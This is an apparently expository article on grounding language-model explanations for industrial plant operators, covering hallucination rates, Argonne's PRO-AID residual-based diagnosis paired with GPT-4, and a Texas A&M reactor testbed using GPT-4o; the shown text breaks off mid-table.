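# Grounding language-model explanations in physical models and sensor data for safety-critical plant operation

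## Plant operation, language models and fabricated answers

Control-room operators at power stations, chemical plants and nuclear reactors watch instruments, respond to alarms and step in when something goes wrong. In the past few years, engineers have begun to offer them language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from very large amounts of text and writes answers in ordinary prose. Given a screen of alarms, a language model can write that a pump is losing flow, that the likely cause is a blocked strainer, and that the operator should check the pressure across it. It can also write this when the strainer is clean. Methods that try to prevent such errors by tying the model's answer to identified evidence are called grounding. They supply the evidence to the model, check the answer against it, or do both.

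### What operators see, and what acts without them

Operators get most of their information about the plant from instruments. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and valve positions, and the control-room screens show them as numbers and as trend lines over the past minutes or hours. When a reading crosses a preset limit, an alarm appears with a short label, such as "P-201 flow low". Many alarms have a written procedure that sets out what to confirm first, which valve to close and when to shut down. The label shows which limit was crossed but rarely why. One failed pump can set off dozens of alarms within a minute, because readings downstream of it go out of range together, and the operator has to work out which fault caused them.

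A plant's control logic, the program in its controllers that turns signals into commands, alarms and shutdowns, moves valves all day without anyone's approval. If a reading reaches a danger limit, the logic can trip the equipment, meaning shut it down automatically to protect it. Designers usually give the most important trips their own sensors and controllers, separate from those for ordinary running. Because a trip follows a fixed rule, engineers can test it before the plant starts. A language model's explanation of an alarm, by contrast, is advice, which has no effect until a person acts on it and may concern a situation for which nobody wrote a rule.

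That separation limits the harm a bad explanation can do, but much expensive damage happens within the trip limits. Suppose a cooling-water pump's flow drops from 400 to 310 cubic metres an hour because the level in its feed tank has fallen and the pump is cavitating, meaning that vapour bubbles form at its inlet and collapse inside it, wearing away the metal. A language model generates an explanation that a strainer downstream has clogged and that running the pump faster will make up the flow. An operator who believes this would lose ten minutes by sending a technician to the strainer, but speeding up the pump would make the cavitation worse, because a faster pump needs more pressure at its inlet.

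An invented explanation can be hard for an operator to spot because it uses the right equipment names and vocabulary, in the same even tone as a correct one. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, had connected an OpenAI model to sensor data from buildings. The model interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next, and its diagnoses often named the wrong component. The researchers note that a wrong diagnosis that leaves a large chiller switching on and off too often can wear out its bearings early.

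### How a language model comes to write a false cause

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one. The usual conversion, for a token with score $z_i$, is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose the text so far is "The low flow is due to a", and three continuations, "blocked", "worn" and "leaking", have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and 2%. Lowering the temperature makes "blocked" come up more reliably. It does nothing to make the strainer blocked. As Freeman and colleagues point out, a low temperature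 reduces the variation between runs but cannot repair a missing or mistaken association in the model itself.

The scores come from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. If most written accounts of low pump flow mention blocked strainers, "blocked" scores well regardless of what has happened at this pump today. The model is least reliable on site-specific facts, because a plant's own equipment lists, fault codes and tolerances seldom appear in public text, and the model fills the gap by analogy with similar equipment. It invents numbers in the same way as causes. Manuals often give a figure after the words "minimum flow", so the model produces a plausible figure there too. Written procedures also put an instruction after an alarm, so the model does the same even where the site has no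 such instruction. Later training can make a model more likely to state that it lacks the information, but the model still generates each token without checking it against the plant.

### Unfaithful answers, and faithful answers to false evidence

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds by how they relate to a source document. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out, and that may be true. The survey also distinguishes factuality, or agreement with the real world, from faithfulness, or agreement with the material supplied.

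For a plant, the second division matters more. An explanation is faithful if it claims nothing beyond the evidence the model was given. In the pump example, suppose that evidence is the flow reading and the motor current. If the model writes "rising vibration points to a damaged impeller", the explanation is unfaithful because nobody supplied a vibration reading. Even if the impeller is damaged, the operator has no reason to believe it, and may assume that a vibration sensor exists.

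Now suppose that the flow meter has drifted and the true flow is still 400. The model writes "flow has fallen to 310, below the limit of 350". This statement is false, but comparing it with the evidence will not expose the error because the statement matches the meter reading. Detecting the error requires another measurement that is inconsistent with that reading. Motor current might provide one here. A centrifugal pump usually draws less power when it moves less water, so a steady current alongside a falling flow reading is a reason to suspect the meter.

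### The chain from the plant to the operator

Several steps usually separate the water in the pipe from the operator's decision, and the two pump examples go wrong at different steps. One step may be a diagnostic tool, meaning software other than a language model that uses plant data to detect a fault or identify its cause. Some of these tools put the readings into physical equations and look for equations that no longer balance. Others learn the patterns of past faults.

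| Link in the chain | What it passes on | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | The real flow, pressure and temperature | Something happens where no instrument measures it, such as a leak between two sensors |
| Sensor | A reading | Drift, bad calibration, or a lost signal that leaves the last value on the screen |
| Diagnostic tool | The name of a fault, or a ranked list | A fault that the tool does not cover, a badly set threshold, a physical model that no longer matches the plant |
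| Generated text | An explanation in prose | An invented cause, an altered number, a dropped qualification, an action with no basis |
| Operator | A decision | A misreading, too much trust in good prose, or too little in a correct warning |

Errors pass from earlier links in the chain to later ones, and seldom the other way. A language model that receives only the name of a fault cannot detect that the diagnostic tool named the wrong one. If it also receives the raw readings, it may be able to detect the mistake, but it is also freer to produce a competing diagnosis. Some designs omit the diagnostic tool and give the readings directly to the language model. This merges two links into one and makes it harder to tell afterwards whether a bad answer came from poor diagnosis or poor wording.

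### Four places to constrain the model

Designers can act on the model at four points, and most working systems use several of them together.

First, software can supply evidence by putting the current readings, the alarm text, the limits and the relevant page of the procedure into the request, so that the model doesn't have to rely on what it absorbed in training. Freeman and colleagues tried a version of this with GPT-5. When they added structured records about the equipment, a judge preferred the answers to those from the plain request in all 100 runs. When they added a glossary of the trade's abbreviations, the judge preferred the answers in 77 of 100. The judge was the same model that had written the answers, and it marked which answer was better without knowing which was true, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem. Another of their methods, which first extracted the facts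 from the request and then wrote the answer from the extract, was preferred in only 34 of 100 runs in its original form. With this method, any fact missed during extraction is unavailable when the answer is written.

Finding a fault is a much larger task for a language model than describing one that a diagnostic tool has already found. When the model only describes the tool's finding, a program can detect a wrong cause in the text by comparing it with the tool's output. Narrowing the task helps even without a diagnostic tool, at least by the same judge's verdicts. Four copies of the model with one analytical job each beat a single copy with all four jobs in 80 out of 100 runs. Because the single copy handled everything in one go, it could make an early error and carry it through to a coherent but wrong conclusion.

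A designer can also restrict the form of the output by requiring a cause chosen from a list, a sensor name, a value and a procedure number instead of free paragraphs. Alansari and Luqman note that hallucination is less frequent in tasks where the model selects from predefined options, which leave little room for fabrication. A model can still select the wrong option, and a list without an entry for "none of these" forces it to name a fault even when the evidence fits none. The format therefore needs to allow abstention, a system's refusal to answer when the request or evidence falls outside what it can support. The most restrictive option is a template, fixed text with slots that software fills, used in place of the model's wording. A template cannot invent a cause, but it also cannot answer questions its author did not foresee, and answering those was much of the reason for using a language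 model.

Last, software can check the answer before the operator reads it. It can compare each number with its source reading, look up each equipment name in the plant's register and match each recommended action to an approved procedure. If a check fails, the system can have the model redraft the answer, use a template instead or show nothing. These checks work well for numbers and names but poorly for claims such as "because the valve closed first". Designers sometimes use a second language model to review such claims, which helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

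### How small error rates compound

An explanation of a fault contains many separate statements about the readings, their order in time, the cause, the equipment involved and the steps to take. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ are right with probability $p^n$. With 20 statements, each right 99% of the time, that probability is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, so nearly one explanation in five contains an error. At 95% per statement, only about 36% of explanations are free of errors. To get 99% of 20-statement explanations entirely right, each statement would have to be right about 99.95% of the time, or one error in 2,000 statements.

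The formula $p^n$ assumes that errors are independent, which is convenient but false. Freeman and colleagues, who use the same formula, warn that a model which misreads one constraint early on tends to get everything that depends on it wrong, so errors cluster. They suggest that this could push the true figure either below or above $p^n$. With 20 statements at 99% each, the chance that all are right is between 80% and 99%, however the errors depend on one another. Clustering moves it towards the upper end, so more explanations are entirely correct, but those with errors are wrong throughout. Such explanations can be harder to catch in a control room because they are consistent with their false premise, whereas a single wrong number may contradict the 19 correct statements around it.

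### How often models fabricate in 2026

No public benchmark measures this on live plant data, but several measure how often models invent information when they answer from supplied documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which a plant could download and run inside its own network. The method generates documents from a database of made-up facts, so a program can mark every answer with certainty. Some trick questions are about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the documents, or a field that a particular document lacks, much as an operator might ask for the vibration of a pump that has no vibration sensor.

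Given 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, and other top models did so for 5% to 7%. Fabrication nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 all 11 models tested exceeded 10%. A snapshot of a few dozen readings is far shorter than any of these inputs, but adding the operating manual may make the input comparably long, so giving a model more evidence can make its answers less grounded.

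Roig also found that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are separate abilities. One large model, Qwen3 235B, answered about 90% of all questions correctly at the shorter length but still fabricated on more than 20% of the traps. A plant that tests a model only on answerable questions would miss these fabrications. Setting the temperature to zero, a common precaution, gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher temperatures.

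Newer models do better on traps, though unevenly. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, put 204 questions to each model to test whether it would make up evidence for a metric that the document does not contain. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent that can take several steps before it answers, scored 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, so the error rate ranged from zero to almost one in five depending on the model. Scores also depend heavily on the test. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a Google benchmark suite, the top-ranked model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 69.0% on answers grounded in a supplied document. None of these percentages can be used as $p$ in the formula above, because they count answers to test questions, while an explanation of a fault is made up of individual statements.

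All of these figures are also averages, and an operator needs the same fault to get a correct explanation every time it occurs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between average and consistent accuracy. Its benchmark, published in November, has 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several chances, they got at least one right answer in every family, so they had the ability but did not apply it reliably.

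The absolute rates are somewhat pessimistic, because each family in the benchmark was built from a prompt that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. The gap between the two ways of scoring does carry over to a plant. A vendor's demonstration in which the model explains one pump fault correctly is a single try, whereas operators may meet variants of that fault, such as at night, with slightly different readings and a differently worded question. Kelly and colleagues also traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped far less than it did on text. This is a reason to give a model the numbers behind a control-room screen, when they are available, rather than a picture of the screen.

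## Argonne's sodium loop, where a physical model diagnoses and GPT-4 explains

A language model given numbers instead of a picture must still work out what the numbers mean. In February 2024, three nuclear engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory outside Chicago, published a design that uses physical equations to interpret the numbers and a language model to explain the result. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnostic tool for nuclear plants. Parts of the system were running a few months earlier. In a set of slides, *Advanced Controls*, Vilim (2023) reported live diagnosis of faults that the team had introduced on purpose, along with an early way to ask PRO-AID in ordinary language how it had reached its answer.

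Dave and colleagues call a system explainable if operators can ask it any question about a diagnosis and receive answers "grounded in physical models, sensor data, and logical reasoning". It is hard to meet both requirements at once. PRO-AID's reports are grounded in this way, but it covers a fixed set of equations and cannot process plain-language questions. GPT-4 accepts any question, including ones that PRO-AID's data cannot answer.

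### A heat exchanger in liquid sodium

The engineers tried their system on the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), an Argonne facility that circulates liquid sodium, which some reactor designs use as coolant. METL has electric heaters in place of a reactor core. Oxygen and water that leak in react with the sodium to form compounds that can settle out as solids, so a side loop cleans the sodium. A pump sends a small part of the flow to a cold trap, which cools the sodium to just above its freezing point. Impurities dissolve less well at that temperature and collect on a steel mesh.

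On its way to the trap, the hot sodium passes through a heat exchanger called the economizer, where it warms the cleaned sodium coming back. PRO-AID monitors the economizer through thermocouples (electrical temperature sensors) at its inlets and outlets. They sit on the outside of the pipes, under insulation, and no instrument measures the sodium's temperature directly. If one thermocouple starts to read 10 °C too high, its reading may still look plausible, and the error can be detected only by comparing the reading with the others.

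### Residuals from a heat balance

PRO-AID starts from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. In a healthy heat exchanger, the heat that the hot stream loses equals the heat that the cold stream gains:

$$w_h c_p\,(T_{h,in}-T_{h,out}) = w_c c_p\,(T_{c,out}-T_{c,in})$$

Here $w$ is the mass flow, $c_p$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of sodium by one degree, $T$ is temperature, and the subscripts $h$ and $c$ stand for the hot and cold streams. Engineers call such an equation an analytical redundancy relation, because it lets them calculate any one reading from the others. The residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation, calculated from the sensor readings. It stays near zero while the exchanger and its sensors are working properly.

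This example uses round numbers, not METL's, to show how a faulty thermocouple changes the residual. Sodium flows at 0.1 kg/s on each side, with $c_p$ at 1.3 kJ/(kg·°C). The hot stream cools from 300 °C to 200 °C and the cold stream warms from 150 °C to 250 °C, so each side comes to 0.1 × 1.3 × 100 = 13 kW and the residual is zero. If the hot-outlet thermocouple reads 210 °C while the sodium stays at 200 °C, the calculated hot-side value falls to 11.7 kW, the cold side stays at 13 kW, and the residual is −1.3 kW.

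The equation ignores heat stored in the metal and heat lost through the insulation, so it holds only while conditions change slowly. A sudden change in flow can produce a residual even when there is no fault.

### When a residual counts as non-zero

Real readings fluctuate, so a residual is never exactly zero. In earlier work on the method, Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2022), used a generalized likelihood ratio test to decide when a residual has really moved. The test compares two accounts of the recent data: that the residual is still fluctuating around zero, or that its average shifted at some earlier moment. For noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$, a common form of the test computes

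$$g_k=\max_{j\le k}\frac{(r_j+\dots+r_k)^2}{2\sigma^2(k-j+1)}$$

where $r_k$ is the latest value of the residual and $j$ runs over every possible moment of change. When $g_k$ exceeds a preset threshold, the residual counts as active.

With random noise of 1 °C on each of the four thermocouples, the heat-balance residual in the example has a standard deviation of 0.26 kW. After a 10 °C bias, each reading adds about 12.5 to $g_k$, which crosses a threshold of 25 after about two readings. A 1 °C bias adds only about 0.125 per reading, so crossing the threshold takes about 200 readings. Nguyen and colleagues limited the test to the last 400 data points. With that limit and these invented figures, a bias below about 0.7 °C would usually not set off the test.

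A lower threshold finds smaller faults but produces more false alarms. These are especially harmful in PRO-AID because it uses consistency-based diagnosis, which infers a fault from the pattern of equations that no longer hold. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) describes the decision logic of such methods as "highly sensitive to false alarms". A single residual that becomes active by chance changes the pattern, which may then match the wrong fault or none.

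### Virtual sensors and fault signatures

A single residual of −1.3 kW shows that something is wrong but not which of the four thermocouples is responsible. PRO-AID therefore needs several equations that depend on different readings. For a heat exchanger it also has a heat-transfer equation, $Q = UA\,\Delta T_{lm}$. $Q$ is the heat passing between the streams and $UA$ is a measure of how easily it passes, which the software fits to data from healthy operation. The last term is a logarithmic average of the temperature differences between the streams at the two ends of the exchanger:

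$$\Delta T_{lm}=\frac{\Delta T_1-\Delta T_2}{\ln(\Delta T_1/\Delta T_2)}$$

In the healthy example the difference is 50 °C at both ends, so the average is also 50 °C and $UA$ is 13/50, or 0.26 kW per degree.

More equations come from virtual sensors, which are values that the software computes from physical laws and other readings. Some fill in for an instrument that the plant lacks, and others replace an existing instrument to give an independent check. In the example, the heat balance gives a virtual hot-outlet temperature of 300 − (250 − 150), or 200 °C, whatever the real thermocouple there reads. The heat-transfer equation can then run once with all four real thermocouples and four more times, each time with a virtual sensor in place of one of them. Taking $Q$ as the mean of the hot-side and cold-side heat, the 10 °C bias at the hot outlet gives these six residuals:

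| Residual | Equation | Thermocouple replaced by a virtual sensor | Value with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Heat balance | None | −1.3 kW |
| r2 | Heat transfer | None | −1.9 kW |
| r3 | Heat transfer | Hot inlet | −2.6 kW |
| r4 | Heat transfer | Hot outlet | 0 |
| r5 | Heat transfer | Cold inlet | −1.3 kW |
| r6 | Heat transfer | Cold outlet | −3.9 kW |

Only r4 stays at zero, because it is the only equation that does not use the faulty thermocouple. The fault can also affect a residual through a virtual sensor. In r3, the software computes the hot-inlet temperature partly from the bad hot-outlet reading and gets 310 °C instead of 300 °C. PRO-AID therefore stores, for every residual, the sensors and components used to compute each virtual value as well as those that enter the equation directly.

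A fault's signature is the set of residuals it makes non-zero. The same reasoning gives signatures for other single faults in the example, with a dot marking each non-zero residual. The last row assumes that one flow meter serves both sides of the exchanger, since the same sodium passes through the trap and returns.

| Fault | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-inlet thermocouple | • | • | | • | • | • |
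| Hot-outlet thermocouple | • | • | • | | • | • |
| Cold-inlet thermocouple | • | • | • | • | | • |
| Cold-outlet thermocouple | • | • | • | • | • | |
| Fouling (deposits that impede heat transfer) | | • | • | • | • | • |
| Flow meter | | • | • | • | • | • |

To identify a fault from the pattern of residuals, the software lists the faults that could have caused each active residual and looks for one that appears in every list. It can also rule out, or "exonerate", a fault that should have activated a residual that stayed inactive. An operator can then reason in reverse, from the proposed fault to the residuals it should activate, and compare those with what happened. Dave and colleagues expect operators to do this naturally, and GPT-4 has to put this part of the reasoning into words.

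Exoneration is reliable only if a fault always activates every residual that depends on it. In the example, a 10 °C bias at the hot inlet changes r2 by only −0.6 kW, because its effects on the two sides of the equation partly cancel. A smaller bias might leave r2 below the threshold while the others cross it, producing a pattern that matches no row of the table.

### Faults that cannot be told apart

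The last two rows of the table are identical. If the flow meter reads 10% low, both sides of the heat balance shrink by the same proportion, so r1 stays at zero, and the five heat-transfer residuals all move by −1.3 kW. If deposits reduce $UA$ by 10%, r1 again stays at zero and the same five residuals move by about −1.4 kW. No reasoning over these six residuals can distinguish a fouled exchanger from a meter that needs recalibration, although the two faults need different repairs. Distinguishing them requires more evidence, such as readings from a second flow meter.

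Such ties are common with the instruments in real plants. Nguyen and colleagues listed 19 possible faults in two feedwater heaters, which preheat the water on its way to a nuclear plant's steam generators, and in the sensors around them. In their table, only seven of the 19 have a unique signature. Fouling in one heater has the same signature as a fault in that heater's steam-pressure sensor, and a tube leak has the same signature in either heater. When the researchers added a 3 °C bias to recorded readings from one heater's inlet thermocouple, the method identified that thermocouple uniquely. The same bias at the outlet left three possible faults. The inlet fault was identifiable because of a sixth equation, which states that the two inlet temperatures should be equal because both heaters receive water from the same pipe.

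The researchers also ran the method on data from a working reactor. Shortly after a startup, four residuals became active. Either fouling in both heaters or a fault in the meter for total feedwater flow could explain them. The researchers thought fouling more likely because a meter would be unlikely to shift over 17 days and then settle. Also, a chemical treatment had removed deposits before the shutdown, and these could have been building up again. The plant operator confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally, but the cause remained unclear. A language model that received this result and wrote "both heaters are fouled" would be presenting the researchers' guess as a finding.

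The installed sensors supported diagnostic models for only five of the feedwater system's ten main components (four heaters, three feed pumps and three drain pumps). Virtual sensors could supply missing flows and temperatures, but not pressures, because the pressure lost along a pipe depends on the flow and the method cannot neglect that loss. The three feed pumps have no equations, so an absence of active residuals is no evidence that they are healthy, and a language model asked about their health should abstain. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML High-Pressure Feedwater System* explains that working out which sensors to add is fairly straightforward, and that the obstacle is the cost of running cables to them.

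### What GPT-4 receives and what it may decide

Dave and colleagues placed a Python program, the Symbolic Engine, between PRO-AID and GPT-4 to select what goes into GPT-4's context, the text the model processes when it answers. The version of GPT-4 they used could hold 8,192 tokens, or about 12 single-spaced pages. METL has more than 1,000 sensors, so one reading from each, at eight tokens for a name and a value, would nearly fill the context. Newer models accept far more text, but Roig found that fabrication rises with the length of the input, which is a reason to keep selecting what to include.

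PRO-AID can periodically export its data as JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. The fixed data covers the physical and virtual sensors, the possible faults, the residuals and what each residual depends on. The data that changes with the plant includes recent readings, the current zero and non-zero residuals, and the latest diagnosis. The Symbolic Engine stores the connections between faults, residuals, components and sensors as a graph. It also buffers past readings and computes statistics from them, so GPT-4 does not have to do the arithmetic.

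An operator reaches GPT-4 through three functions:

- `fault_query` returns the current diagnosis with the residuals and sensors behind it.
- `custom_query` takes any question in ordinary language.
- `query_sensor_data` takes the name of a sensor and returns GPT-4's interpretation of the statistics for it.

The queries leave GPT-4 different amounts of freedom. With `fault_query`, it does little more than restate what the graph contains. With `query_sensor_data`, it judges whether a sensor looks healthy, which is a small diagnosis separate from PRO-AID's. With `custom_query`, the operator can ask for anything. The operator can also save an answer in the context to continue the conversation, but any mistake in that answer then becomes part of the evidence for the next one.

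One of the paper's stated objectives is to reduce hallucination by constraining GPT-4's output, but the mechanism it describes constrains the input. The Symbolic Engine selects the facts GPT-4 receives. The paper describes no step in which software checks the finished text against the graph, the readings or PRO-AID's diagnosis before the operator reads it.

The paper is also unclear about whether PRO-AID or GPT-4 matches the signature to the fault. In one passage PRO-AID makes the diagnosis, and in another GPT-4 "employs logical reasoning to deduce" it. If PRO-AID's answer was already in the context, GPT-4 only had to copy it. If GPT-4 did the matching, its success is more impressive, but the diagnosis is open to the errors the design was meant to prevent.

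### A 10 °C bias on thermocouple TC 117

For the experiment, METL's operators added 10 °C to the output of TC 117, the thermocouple at the economizer's hot-side outlet, about 500 seconds into the recording. Residuals r1, r2, r3, r5 and r6 became active about a minute later, because the statistical test needs enough evidence to rule out noise. The pattern correctly identified fault F6, a sensor fault at TC 117.

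Dave and colleagues do not discuss why r4 stayed quiet, but the sensor lists in GPT-4's printed answer suggest a reason. Residual r1 is a heat balance and r2 a heat-transfer equation, and both use thermocouples TC 114, TC 117, TC 119 and TC 116. The others have names that mark them as copies of the heat-transfer equation, each with one thermocouple missing and a virtual temperature sensor in its place:

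| Residual | Name ends in | Thermocouple missing | Virtual sensor used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| r3 | copy0 | TC 114 | VT 101 |
| r4 | not printed | not printed | not printed |
| r5 | copy2 | TC 119 | VT 103 |
| r6 | copy3 | TC 116 | VT 104 |

Residual r4 probably did not activate because it is "copy1", which uses VT 102 in place of TC 117 and so does not depend on the faulty sensor. This is an inference from the numbering, but it agrees with the worked example, where a bias at the hot outlet also activates every residual except r4.

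If the inference is right, the diagnosis depended on r4 staying inactive. The flow meter FT 103 and TC 117 both appear in the lists for all five active residuals, so those residuals alone can't rule out either one. A faulty flow meter should also have activated r4, so r4's inactivity rules out the meter. An operator checking the diagnosis would want to know that r4 was inactive.

### GPT-4's four printed answers

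The paper prints four answers, one each from `fault_query` and `custom_query` and two from `query_sensor_data`. The `fault_query` answer correctly names F6 and lists the five active residuals with their inputs. It ends with an accurate list of five physical sensors "involved in these residuals", but omits the virtual sensors without noting the omission. Dave and colleagues go further and describe the five sensors as responsible for triggering the residuals, and later as potentially faulty. Only TC 117 was responsible. The other four supplied correct readings to equations that also used TC 117's incorrect one, so an operator who suspected all five would inspect four healthy instruments.

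The engineers then used `custom_query` to ask why the other faults had been ruled out. GPT-4 answered that they did not match the signature of F6 because they would have triggered a different set of residuals. This is true but nearly circular. The answer doesn't name any residual that rules out a particular fault, and it never mentions r4. GPT-4 also said that every fault in the system has a unique signature. That may hold for the faults that PRO-AID covers at METL, but it would be false for 12 of the 19 faults at the feedwater heaters.

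GPT-4 listed the exonerated faults as F1, F2, F3, F4, F7, F8 and F9. It correctly left out F6, the diagnosed fault, but F5 is also missing, and neither GPT-4 nor the paper explains why. The inventory may have no F5, or GPT-4 may have dropped it. A more troubling possibility is that F5 and F6 share a signature, so PRO-AID could not have told them apart, though Dave and colleagues write that the signature corresponds to a unique fault. A few lines of code comparing GPT-4's list with the inventory would have resolved this before anyone read the answer.

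The sensor answers are weaker. For the faulty TC 117, GPT-4 described a sudden rise in the average and standard deviation after the 11th data point. It also described a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal's fluctuations spread over frequencies, and concluded that there might be a fault. For the healthy TC 119, it described a steadily rising average, a rising standard deviation that made the readings "less consistent over time", and again a fall in spectral entropy. It concluded that TC 119 was operating normally.

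Dave and colleagues rightly call this conclusion correct, since the operators had altered only TC 117, but it doesn't follow from the evidence that GPT-4 gave. GPT-4 could have explained why only one set of rising figures was alarming by pointing out that the change was sudden at TC 117 and not at TC 119, but it did not make this comparison. The verdict on TC 119 is arguably a hallucination, even though it is true, because the stated evidence does not support it. If the context already contained PRO-AID's diagnosis, GPT-4 may have fitted its verdict to that diagnosis. Running `query_sensor_data` without the diagnosis in the context would have tested this.

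None of the four answers contains a temperature, a flow or the size of the bias. An operator learns that TC 117 has a fault but not that it reads about 10 °C high, which would matter for deciding whether the loop can keep running until someone replaces the sensor. The lack of these values also means the demonstration did not test whether GPT-4 quotes plant values correctly, which language models often fail to do.

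### The claim to eliminate hallucinations

Argonne National Laboratory wrote in its July 2024 press release, *Smart Diagnostics*, that the Symbolic Engine constrains what GPT-4 can produce, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations". The release also describes explanations that cover how to address a fault, but none of the four printed answers recommends an action.

The claim rests on four printed answers about one injected fault in one sensor. Dave and colleagues did not count hallucinations, repeat the questions or run GPT-4 without the Symbolic Engine for comparison. Even if all four answers had been flawless, the error rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 1% at that level would take about 300 independent answers without an error. The fault was also easy for GPT-4 because the signature pointed to a single sensor. GPT-4 would have had more opportunity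 to invent something if the diagnosis could not separate fouling from a faulty flow meter, if the fault was outside the inventory, or if the question was about a pump with no diagnostic model.

The paper supports the narrower claim that PRO-AID found the injected fault using equations GPT-4 could not alter, and that GPT-4 then named the fault correctly. An engineer can check the residuals without relying on the generated text.

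### PRO-AID since 2024

Argonne has continued to develop the tool. A February 2026 press release, *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing*, describes PRO-AID as "successfully tested" at METL (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026). It also reports that researchers are putting an AI system at an experimental facility through a full regulatory review to see how well it meets safety standards. Argonne's current PRO-AID page also reports tests on various light-water reactors, work with data from two US nuclear utilities and studies with plant operators in a full simulator. The page gives no error rate for the diagnoses or for the language model's explanations.

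PRO-AID now ranks candidate faults from most to least probable, which suits cases such as the feedwater heaters better than naming a single fault. A ranking also gives the language model more to get wrong, because a faithful explanation has to keep the second candidate and the probabilities. If the model shortens "fouling, or possibly the flow meter" to "fouling", the reader loses the reason to check the meter.

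When the software decides that a sensor has failed, it removes that sensor and recomputes the virtual ones so monitoring can continue. In the worked example, the hot-outlet thermocouple is removed, so the heat balance has to supply the missing temperature and can no longer serve as a check. Only one usable residual, r4, remains. A second fault would still show up, but its signature would be the same whichever of the remaining sensors had failed. An explanation written after the removal would need to mention this reduced ability to locate faults, because the screen would otherwise look as healthy as before.

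The tool also adjusts its model parameters during operation to follow changes in the system. If a thermocouple drifts by a fraction of a degree each week, repeated adjustment could fit the model to the drift and keep the residual near zero. Argonne's page does not explain how PRO-AID distinguishes a change in the plant from sensor drift.

The newest component uses generative AI at the start of the process as well as the end. PRO-AID builds its equations from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how pipes, equipment and sensors connect. A model that can read images now converts this diagram into the input file, which saves an engineer a good deal of typing. But the conversion relies on visual perception, which caused most of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues found in their benchmark. Some misreadings would show up early, because equations with a swapped inlet and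 outlet would not fit data from healthy operation. However, a bypass line missing from the file could go unnoticed while its valve stayed shut. When the valve opened, the flows would no longer balance, PRO-AID could report a leak or a failed flow meter, and the language model would explain a fault that didn't exist.

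## Live readings and simulator results supplied to the model

At Argonne, PRO-AID interpreted the readings before GPT-4 wrote anything. A simpler form of grounding omits that step. Software puts the current numbers into the request, or lets the language model run a simulator, and the model interprets the results itself. Engineers don't have to write fault signatures, but the model can draw wrong conclusions even when every number it receives is correct.

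### From the sensors at Texas A&M to GPT-4o

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for a test loop at Texas A&M University. Four electric heaters totaling 15.7 kW take the place of nuclear fuel. Three linked circuits carry the heat away, and a motor-driven rod imitates a reactor's control rod. A digital twin simulates the loop and uses live data to stay in step with it. A neural network speeds up the twin, so it can forecast the loop's next steady state in 0.57 seconds.

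When an operator types a question, software reads the sensors, calculates a few more values and labels each reading with its location and unit. It then adds the twin's forecast and sends everything to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fixed instructions give the model the loop's temperature limits, 80°C for the circuits and 200°C for the heaters. GPT-4o has no tools, so it cannot run the twin or fetch earlier readings and works only from one snapshot and one forecast. The paper describes no check on the model's reply before it appears on the operator's screen. A separate controller handles the safety interlocks.

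The loop generates no electricity, so the software calculates "electricity power" by multiplying the heaters' total power by 0.45, a typical efficiency for a high-temperature molten-salt reactor. With the heaters at 5 kW, that gives 2.25 kW. Elsewhere in the paper, the 45% applies to the heat that reaches the third circuit, which gives 1.889 kW for the same 5 kW. GPT-4o could quote either figure correctly, and an operator could still mistake it for a measurement. Comparing the reply with the prompt would not reveal that the figure depends on an assumed efficiency and on where the software applies it.

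### A start-up from idle

In the demonstration, the loop was idle and an operator asked for 1.89 kW of this notional electricity. The question called for an analysis of the present state, a forecast and any safety concerns. The prompt, which the paper prints in full, set the idle readings beside the twin's forecast for the loop under load:

| Quantity | Idle reading | Twin's forecast | GPT-4o's comment on the present state |
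|---|---|---|---|
| Heating power | 0.00 kW | 5.33 kW | Not generating the required power |
| Control rod | 100% inserted | 65.91% | Not aligned with the expected position |
| Water leaving the heaters | 26.39°C | 37.71°C | "Insufficient heat generation" |
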